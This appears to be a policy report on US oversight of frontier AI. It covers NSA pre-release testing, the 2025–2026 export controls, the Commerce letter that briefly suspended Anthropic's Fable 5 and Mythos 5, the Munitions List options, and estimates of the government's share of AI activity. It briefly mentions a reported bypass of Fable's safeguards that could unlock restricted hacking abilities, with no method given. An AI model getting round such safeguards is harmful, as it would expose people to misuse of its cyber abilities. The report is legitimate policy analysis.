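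The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess the tests, and having a civilian standards agency publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers have the necessary clearances and do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on government funding, often from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the Pentagon.

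The government has reportedly also become less open about its civilian testing. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments.

### The status of a tested model

Designating a model as covered does not by itself classify it. Officials can classify the NSA's threshold, tests and scores because these are government information, but weights that a company trained with its own money ordinarily are not government information. The order treats the copy that the government holds for 30 days as the company's confidential property, so an official would have only a weak argument that the government controls it.

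The developer can still acquire classified information even if it has never sold anything to a defense agency. If the NSA tells the developer how its model performed, some employees may know classified facts about a product that the public can use. They might then be unable to tell colleagues or customers why the company delayed a release or added a safeguard.

Testing could also reduce what a developer must report under California's SB 53. The developer would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement with the government, which might count as a federal contract under that law even though the developer sold nothing. If it did, and its terms forbade the developer to disclose something the state requires it to report, the developer would not have to report that information.

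The NSA wants to use frontier models as well as assess them. Defense One cites reporting by The New York Times that the agency was already using a version of Mythos experimentally, partly to look for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The order calls for limits on the government's "use" of models it receives for review, but the White House has not published them. If the limits allow intelligence work as well as testing, the model would be more than a civilian product under inspection, because the NSA could use it operationally during those 30 days, before any of the company's own customers had seen it.

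## Export controls on AI models, 2025 to 2026

The June 2026 order relies on developers to volunteer their models, but export rules can require a license for a model that no agency has tested, bought or classified. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for the Commerce Department, wrote such a requirement for the most advanced models but never enforced it. In June 2026, the department imposed a much broader requirement on Anthropic by private letter and withdrew it 18 days later.

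### Category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered model weights that developers kept private, if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. It also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. California later chose almost the same threshold for SB 53.

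BIS concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. A rival can often find the design and code publicly or work them out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Anyone who steals the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily and send copies anywhere. The bureau used computing power as a rough measure of a model's ability and left room to adopt a better measure.

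The rule had wide exceptions:

- It did not cover published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.
- It did not cover a closed model that took less computing to train than a model as capable as the best open one would need. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved.
- Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partners, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, could receive weights without a license in most of the world if they met security conditions.
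- Foreign employees of those companies did not need a deemed-export license, the kind that applies when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.
- The rule put no new limits on using a model through an application or programming interface.

For recipients outside the partner group, BIS would start from a presumption that it should refuse the license.

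These terms restricted where copies of the weights could be kept and who could hold them, but did not affect most of a frontier developer's business. A student in Brazil could still have asked the model questions, and a Chinese researcher at an American laboratory could have helped train it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that its staff would not enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, though many people took the announcement for a repeal. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May,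 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that the enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the 2025 framework on 19 November 2026 as part of a rule about chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule confirmed that the government had never enforced the framework. The repeal removed category 4E091 but kept a few of the chip provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

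### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic meant for vetted organizations, lacked some of these safeguards. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through the company's cybersecurity program, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

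At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a license for a named item or transaction. This one required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

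Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models online. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, apologized to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

The concern was a reported way around Fable's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told senior officials that researchers could use this method to reach the model's restricted hacking skills. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) identified the company as Amazon and reported the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

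Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the letter gave no details and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It also warned that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

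Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and a demonstration that turns up minor flaws doesn't show how much a skilled attacker could have achieved with the same method. But the company's claim about other models was specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government has not published the evaluation it says it relied on. If rival models could do the same things, restricting two of Anthropic's would have achieved little.

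A nationality rule was an odd response to a weak safeguard, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. But export law is about foreigners, so Commerce could not use it to order Anthropic to fix the safeguard or suspend the models for everyone. The shutdown went further than the letter required because Anthropic had no other way to comply at short notice.

#### Partial relief and withdrawal

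Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, allowed Anthropic to again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

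Mythos 5, which by design had fewer safeguards than Fable, came back first. That order makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who was using the model, because it could approve a short list of organizations but not the general public. It fits less well with a concern about Fable's safeguards.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that exports and deemed exports no longer required a license. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide.

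Anthropic had thus accepted conditions on its civilian products without any published rule requiring them. In the earlier letter, Lutnick had also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but Axios noted that he did not elaborate. Without the text of these commitments, outsiders cannot tell whether they go beyond the security work Anthropic was already doing.

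### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

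Mayer Brown accepted that the second ground had some factual basis, since a foreign intelligence service would want a model with strong hacking skills. But BIS had never used that ground to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government could answer that a spy could easily evade a country list by opening an account through a front company in a friendly country. But the same is true of almost any online service, so this reasoning would let BIS impose worldwide licensing on nearly all of them under a section written about particular countries.

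On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the procedure behind the first ground in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

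Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the issue with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for such evaluations.

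Kessler's answer is stronger on the second ground than on the first. BIS regularly sends is-informed letters under the EAR without consulting other departments. But the representatives were asking about a process in the 2018 Act, and BIS's usual practice for sending letters cannot override a step that Congress requires. The government's best reply is that Congress allowed interim controls so that Commerce could act before a slow process ends. The representatives read the Act as requiring Commerce to at least identify the technology through that process before imposing interim controls.

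### Treating a model as technology

The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for a jet engine. In his letter, Lutnick treated the two models as technology but did not identify any item that they were needed to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown concluded that Commerce had never before controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. The EAR definition lists "models" among the forms that information can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and cannot have referred to systems like Claude.

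Lutnick could not easily have used category 4E091, the only published rule on the subject, even though it was still in the regulations in June 2026. It did not restrict online use, and its exemption for employees would have covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so he had to go beyond it to reach the people he wanted to.

#### Remote access as an export

Lutnick's treatment of remote use broke more sharply with past policy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that, under this position, a company may run software on an American server and let foreigners use it if they cannot download it and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. The three opinions were still on the bureau's website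 when Lutnick wrote his letter.

Anthropic's customers fit this description well, because they send questions and get answers but never receive the weights. Within days, Alasdair Phillips-Robins argued in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026) that there was no "export" for the letter to restrict.

The government has a narrower argument, which is that an answer can itself contain controlled technology. The old opinions never protected a company that sent such technology abroad, so if a user in another country got Fable 5 to write something that the EAR control, delivering that answer might be an export even under the traditional view. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce may have been worried about such outputs and not about models in general. However, this argument would justify controls on only a small class of answers, and Lutnick's letter covered every conversation,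 whatever its subject.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS express power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown saw the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

BIS took a more cautious approach in November with a rule on chips. It requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center that will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts doing so later also needs a license. In both cases the license is for the chips and their change of use, which the EAR already covered. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The Bureau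 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a measure about chips and servers, not models. If BIS had fully adopted the theory in Lutnick's letter, it could probably have written a simpler rule that treated remote access itself as the export.

### Deemed exports and foreign staff

A typical deemed export happens when a foreign engineer at an American company reads controlled drawings or source code. People on temporary work visas count as foreign for this purpose, but U.S. permanent residents do not.

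The idea fits some of Anthropic's employees much better than it fits the company's customers, because a researcher who can copy the weights or read the training code has access to what a rival government would most want to steal, and a chatbot user does not. Lutnick's letter treated both groups alike, so the company's foreign staff needed a license to use Mythos 5 until the second letter two weeks later, and to use Fable 5 until the withdrawal on 30 June. If the control had lasted a year, it could have forced the company to move foreign researchers off the models they had helped to build.

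The letter also caused problems for American companies that used the models. Greenberg Traurig warned them in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to look beyond people who log in directly. A sales platform, a programming tool or an autonomous agent can send requests to a model without its user noticing, and some software switches to the newest model automatically. To comply with a lasting control, a company would have had to know the nationality of everyone whose requests might reach the model, including contractors and staff of foreign affiliates. Many would probably have switched to a model without restrictions.

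### The lawsuit and the case for a public rule

Anthropic complied and negotiated. It had recently filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation above $900 billion and was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. Wingrove and Metz reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Dario Amodei stayed away to reduce friction.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The company, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond what Congress had authorized. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from much of the ordinary law on reviewing agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not merely that it reasoned badly. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have tested whether remote access is an export.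 But the withdrawal on 30 June gave the government a good argument that the court had nothing left to decide, and no ruling is known.

While that question is unsettled, Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who skip the voluntary process in the June order, S&P Global reported. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model therefore has to consider that Commerce might impose a license requirement overnight, even if the developer doubts that the requirement would survive in court.

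Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, without rules that applied equally to all. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

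The best defense of the letter is that it was fast. Commerce acted three days after the models came out, and no agency could have written a new rule in that time. But Commerce could write the thresholds beforehand. Mayer Brown pointed out that the EAR have a holding category, 0Y521, for new technologies that need controls before BIS has settled on a permanent entry. Commerce could use it to publish technical limits, which would give companies some idea in advance of whether their models were at risk and still let Commerce act within days.

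### Moving weights to the Munitions List

The State Department could impose stricter controls by adding model weights to the US Munitions List, which covered civilian encryption until 1996. The department is not known to have proposed this. Listing the weights would make them defense articles under ITAR, which would affect developers even inside the United States.

The company would have to register with the State Department, because American manufacturers of defense articles must do so whether or not they export. It would also need approval before foreign employees worked with the weights. Unlike category 4E091, ITAR has no general exemption for commercial employers. The State Department's policy is to deny nearly all licenses for countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it considers every citizenship a person has held, while Commerce normally looks at the most recent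 one. A researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen could therefore count as Canadian under the EAR but still be refused under ITAR.

| | Category 4E091 (never enforced) | June 2026 letter | Munitions List (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Whatever weights the new entry describes |
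| Developer's foreign staff | Exempt at companies from the US and 18 partners | License required until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 | Approval normally required |
| Online use by foreigners | No new limits | License required | Unclear, but possibly a defense service |
| Sending weights to China | Presumption of denial | License required, as for every foreign country | Denied in nearly all cases |

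The ITAR might reach online use more easily than the EAR do. The ITAR regulate defense services as well as defense articles, and helping a foreigner use a defense article can count as a defense service. The State Department could argue that a company provides a defense service when it runs listed weights for foreign customers, without having to show that anything crossed a border.

The legal steps are surprisingly short. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule that revised the Munitions List, shows how the department adds an item under the Arms Export Control Act:

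1. It picks the item for review, using suggestions from the public, consultations with other agencies, companies' requests for rulings on which rules apply to their products, and its own monitoring of technology.
2. It decides whether the item gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage" or, in the case of a weapon, has an inherently military function.
3. It consults other agencies, then describes the item in a new entry and publishes the rule in the Federal Register.

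The State Department does not have to ask for public comments before changing the US Munitions List, because it relies on an exception for military and foreign affairs. It did ask for comments on the 2025 revisions, which it published in January and put into effect in September. Once an item is on the list, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally stop applying to it.

Widespread civilian use would not exempt a model from export controls. In 2025, companies complained that a new entry for large underwater drones covered vehicles used in ocean research and the oil and gas industry. The department kept the entry because buyers could easily turn such vehicles into weapons, though it added a license exemption for some activities. The entry covers vehicles above 3,000 pounds, using weight as a rough proxy for the ability to carry weapons. A computing threshold would serve much the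 same purpose for AI.

The department would find it harder to show that a general-purpose model gives a critical advantage. A model that finds unknown software flaws is valuable to an intelligence agency, but the advantage shrinks if foreign developers offer something similar. Control would also be far more disruptive than for underwater drones. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a developer could hardly run a service of that size if it needed State Department approval for its foreign users.

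A listing would probably also end up in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. ITAR would be a poor basis for such a system, since Judge Patel ruled in 1996 that its licensing of encryption software was unconstitutional, partly because it lacked those protections.

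A narrower entry would be easier to defend. The State Department could list only weights that a developer has trained further for a military or intelligence task, and leave the commercial model under the EAR. Some of these versions may need no new entry, because the Munitions List already covers software and technical data directly related to the weapons on it. For example, if OpenAI trained a model to guide one of Anduril's listed counter-drone systems, that version might fall under ITAR from the start.

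## How much frontier AI work could pass through these routes

For four days in late June 2026, the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic were under government restrictions. Commerce's export letter still covered Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Yet defense and intelligence sales probably made up less than 1 percent of the two companies' revenue. The share of frontier AI work that could pass through these routes therefore depends on whether it is measured by models, revenue, research spending, computing power or staff.

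Each of these shares is a simple fraction:

share = activity under a route ÷ all frontier activity

The numerator and denominator have to cover the same companies and the same period. The revenue and research spending estimates below cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google sells its models inside many other products and xAI's sales are mixed with advertising on the social network X. The estimates count a defense purchase as activity under a route even when it leaves the model's legal status unchanged, so they are a better measure of how much the government buys than of how much work has become secret.

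### Revenue

The simplest estimate compares the Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' revenue. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement with a $200 million ceiling, and OpenAI's had the same ceiling. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the two companies' combined annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. If the Pentagon had paid both ceilings in full within one year, the awards would have equaled 0.4 percent of that revenue.

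The true figure for the awards is probably lower. The Pentagon has since canceled Anthropic's agreement, which leaves only OpenAI's. Unless later additions raised its $200 million ceiling, that agreement would come to 0.2 percent if the Pentagon paid the full amount within one year, or 0.1 percent a year over two years. The Pentagon had legally committed less than $2 million at signing.

The denominator has also grown very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Axios (2026) had reported a higher figure of about $120 billion in July, based on data from an investment research platform. The best recent figures give a similar total of about $118 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, or $67.8 billion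 at an annual rate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October.

Those two figures use different accounting methods. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills reported that OpenAI's figure would be $70 billion under Anthropic's method, which would bring the total to about $138 billion. At their full ceilings, the two awards would be 0.3 percent of either total.

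#### Government sales beyond the awards

A better numerator comes from the declarations that Anthropic's executives filed in court in March 2026. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. More than $150 million of recurring revenue was tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts. The chief financial officer was less precise, saying that "hundreds of millions" in 2026 revenue from work for the department alone was at risk.

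When these forecasts were made, Anthropic was planning for a little over $15 billion of revenue in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*. On that plan, the public sector would have supplied about 3 percent of revenue and the Defense Department about 1 percent. But Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the same government sales would be 1 percent and 0.3 percent of it. The government's share would have fallen by two thirds because civilian sales grew so fast, without any agency buying less.

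Government sales might also have beaten the forecast without the dispute. Anthropic's head of public sector told the court that the recurring revenue rate from those customers had quadrupled between December and January. But one good month from a small base is weak evidence of a trend, and government sales would need many more like it to keep pace with the civilian business.

The $500 million figure overstates national-security work because it includes civilian agencies. One loss Anthropic described in court came when a partner using Claude for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival model. Anthropic had expected more than $100 million of further business from that project, none of it defense work.

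The same figure may leave out some indirect sales. Agencies often get a model as part of another company's product, as the Pentagon did with Claude inside Palantir's software. S&P Global reported that Microsoft has also built Anthropic's products into services it sells to the Pentagon. Depending on the contract, the developer may record such a sale as government business, as ordinary commercial business, or only in part. Defense contractors also buy AI for their own staff. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer might use the same subscription to work on a fighter and an airliner, and nobody outside the manufacturer could tell how much of the bill was for each.

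A reasonable estimate for all this is $200 million to $1 billion a year for the two companies together. The low end is OpenAI's $200 million award spread over two years, plus an assumed $100 million a year from indirect sales. The high end is what the companies would bring in if each sold about as much to governments as Anthropic had expected to, counting all of it as national-security work. The range is 0.2 to 0.8 percent of $118 billion.

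#### Double counting

Adding up every company's government contracts would give a much higher number, but it would count some of the same money more than once. Suppose an agency pays a contractor $150 for an intelligence tool, and the contractor spends $100 of that on Claude through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. The contractor reports $150 of revenue, Anthropic $100 and the cloud provider perhaps $20. Those revenues add up to $270, but the government spent only $150, of which $100 went on the model.

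Developers also buy from one another. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing. Adding SpaceX's revenue to Anthropic's would count $15 billion a year twice, once when customers pay Anthropic for Claude and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing. This would inflate total revenue and make the government's share of it look smaller than it is.

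SpaceX's prospectus could also mislead in the other direction, because the government's share of revenue is for the whole company, not for xAI alone. One-fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That is about $3.7 billion, more than the $3.2 billion that Tunguz, a venture capitalist, gives for the whole AI segment, including advertising on X. So at least some of the government's money paid for things outside that segment, and most of it probably paid for rockets and satellites.

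xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has a lot at stake in its dealings with the federal government. But Semafor reported that SpaceX warned investors it might put its own plans for orbital computing ahead of new government work.

The routes also overlap. One copy of a model on a classified network can come under a prototype agreement, need cleared engineers and contain export-controlled technology. It should count only once, so the shares for separate routes cannot be added together.

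### Research spending and computing power

Government money probably pays for an even smaller part of frontier research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year at that rate. If Anthropic spends a quarter to a half of this on research and training, and OpenAI spends a similar amount, the two companies together spend $35 billion to $70 billion a year on research. If agencies pay for $50 million to $200 million of it, their share is 0.1 to 0.6 percent. OpenAI's spending is the weakest assumption, but doubling or halving it would not lift the share above 1 percent.

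Developers do not need the government's capital either. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

Public computing budgets are small compared with private AI spending. Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX is slightly more than the $1.2 billion the White House requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and facilities in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. By November, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the whole Genesis Mission.

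A comparison of power use gives a similar result. Venado, the classified Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's o3, has 2,560 chips. It would draw about 5 megawatts at 2 kilowatts per chip, a generous estimate that includes cooling. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements that would give Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom. Venado's draw is about 0.05 percent of those 10 gigawatts. This understates the government's present share, because much of the contracted capacity does not exist yet and Venado is only one government machine.

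The government's share of developers' revenue also gives an estimate of its share of their computing. If agencies pay ordinary prices, their share of the computing that serves customers is about the same as their share of revenue. But developers also use computing for research and training, and almost none of that is for the government. If half of all computing serves customers, the government's share of the total is half its revenue share, or about 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

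The calculation has to correct for idle chips on classified networks, and this correction affects the result more than any other assumption. A commercial data center can switch a chip from one customer to another within seconds, while chips on a classified network sit idle when analysts go home. If the government needs up to three times as many chips for the same work, its share could reach 1.3 percent.

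### Staff

No developer is known to have published how many of its employees hold security clearances, so any estimate of the staff involved is mostly guesswork. In a company of 5,000 people, 25 to 150 employees, or 0.5 to 3 percent, might work mainly on classified projects, installing models, maintaining filters and visiting military headquarters. The Army's seven part-time technology executives hardly affect the total.

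The staff share is probably higher than the revenue share because government customers need so much individual attention. Even a single classified network needs engineers who are allowed into the building, while a million people can subscribe to a chatbot without speaking to anyone at the company.

Export rules could affect far more employees than clearances do. If a third of a laboratory's researchers were foreign nationals, a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June would cover all of them at once, even if the company had no defense contract.

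### Models

Counting models gives the highest figures, but they depend heavily on the definition. The Pentagon gave its 2025 frontier AI awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. By September 2026, at least three of the four had a model in use on a classified network, and Google had an agreement to supply one. Most leading developers therefore qualify if one classified copy is enough to count, but no known model qualifies if the original must be secret.

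Unlike a contract, a license requirement can cover the original model, every copy and every customer. Commerce's letter named only two models, but they were Anthropic's newest and most capable. The company has warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The June shutdown did little visible damage to Anthropic's revenue, which grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter. Growth slowed to 47 percent only in the quarter after the models returned. This is poor evidence that such orders generally do little financial harm, because the models had been available for only three days, so few customers can have depended on them, and the older models stayed online.

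An order that stopped sales of an established product line would be much more expensive. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day, almost as much as the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's Pentagon award. OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, so an 18-day halt to all its sales would cost it about $2.5 billion. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), said after the June letter that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because it could lose billions in the same way. An 18-day order would cost OpenAI that much only if it covered nearly everything the company sells.

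The supply-chain designation had a similarly wide reach, although it pushed Anthropic out of defense work. Before the designation, Anthropic expected about 1 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from the Defense Department. Yet it estimated that the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions" that year, and even $2 billion would have been 13 percent of its planned revenue. Much of the feared loss was in the private sector. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble. Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm, so its estimates are probably toward the high end, but the specific contracts are stronger evidence.

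### What classified budgets could hide

Intelligence agencies do not publish most of their contracts, so the government's true share of revenue could be higher than the estimate. Companies normally include classified sales in their total revenue even if they cannot name the customer, so a secret contract would raise the government's share without changing the $118 billion total. Each $1 billion a year in unpublished contracts would raise the share by about 0.8 percentage points.

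Secret contracts would have to bring in about $3.4 billion a year to supply 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. An agency spending billions would be among the largest of these customers, unless it bought through a cloud company or contractor, as agencies often do. Anthropic's own forecast of public-sector sales makes secret sales on this scale unlikely for early 2026, and the designation has since made such purchases harder for the Pentagon's agencies.

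Secrecy could distort the computing estimate much more. An agency may run a model on its own machines and pay the developer only a license fee, or download an open model such as Llama and pay nothing. A large classified data center running open weights could therefore do frontier work for national security without appearing in any developer's revenue, and outsiders might learn of it only from building permits or electricity use.

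### Three scenarios

The ranges below are this report's estimates, not published figures. Each low value combines the assumptions that give the smallest share, and each high value combines those that give the largest.

| Measure | Present practice | Expanded voluntary work | Wartime compulsion | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.2–0.8% | 0.8–5% | 11–60% | Indirect sales now; civilian growth later; computing taken in a war |
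| Research spending | 0.1–0.6% | 0.5–5% | 10–70% | Whether the government directs the main training runs |
| Computing power | 0.1–1.3% | 0.4–7.5% | 20–60% | Idle chips on classified networks; in a war, how much the president takes |
| Staff | 0.5–3% | 2–10% | 5–50% | Whether the main training runs are secret |
| Leading developers with a model in classified use | At least 3 of 4 | All or nearly all | All | What counts as a separate model |
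| Original models kept secret | None known | None or a few | From a few to nearly all | Whether a model has abilities the government wants to hide |

#### Present practice

In this scenario, the arrangements of late 2026 continue. Agencies buy copies of commercial models, the main training runs stay civilian, and the government tests new models before release when developers agree. Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts. The percentages are the ones calculated above.

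The revenue share would be even smaller if it were measured against the whole generative AI market. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate that this market is approaching $200 billion a year. But the calculation would then also have to include the government's purchases from other companies, and no comparable figure exists for those.

#### Expanded voluntary work

In this scenario, the developers accept most defense requests, and agencies spend $3 billion to $10 billion a year with OpenAI and Anthropic by about 2029. Anthropic projected in court that its public-sector business alone would reach "multiple billions" within five years, which gives some support to the lower part of this range. The scenario also assumes that the two companies' combined revenue reaches $200 billion to $400 billion and that their research spending equals half of that. Agencies would pay for $1 billion to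 $5 billion of the research, mainly to adapt models for classified work. In a company of 5,000, between 100 and 500 people would work mainly on classified projects.

Congress was already working to make such purchases easier in 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the annual defense bill. The House version would apply fewer standard contract clauses to commercial products and speed up earlier reforms of commercial buying. The Senate version would place commercial-buying experts in some Pentagon programs but also add reporting requirements. Lawmakers in both chambers worried that the Pentagon had not used the flexible powers it already had. If they were right, easier rules alone would not raise spending to $10 billion.

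Civilian growth is the bigger obstacle to a high government share of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. If it reached $1 trillion, $10 billion of government spending would be 1 percent. To keep the same share, agencies would have to increase their purchases as fast as banks and software companies do, but Congress approves agency budgets a year at a time. A slump in civilian demand could raise the government's share faster than any increase in defense spending, and would make the developers more dependent on government money.

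#### Wartime compulsion

The last scenario assumes a major war, a Defense Production Act still in force, and courts that let the president use the act broadly. In this scenario, the president takes 20 to 60 percent of the leading developers' computing power for defense. No AI precedent supports these numbers. At the low end, most civilian services would keep running, with delays and higher prices. At the high end, companies would have to drop many ordinary customers.

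The revenue share then depends on what the government pays. If it takes a fraction *g* of the capacity that serves customers and pays a fraction *p* of the civilian price, its share of revenue is:

*gp* ÷ (*gp* + 1 − *g*)

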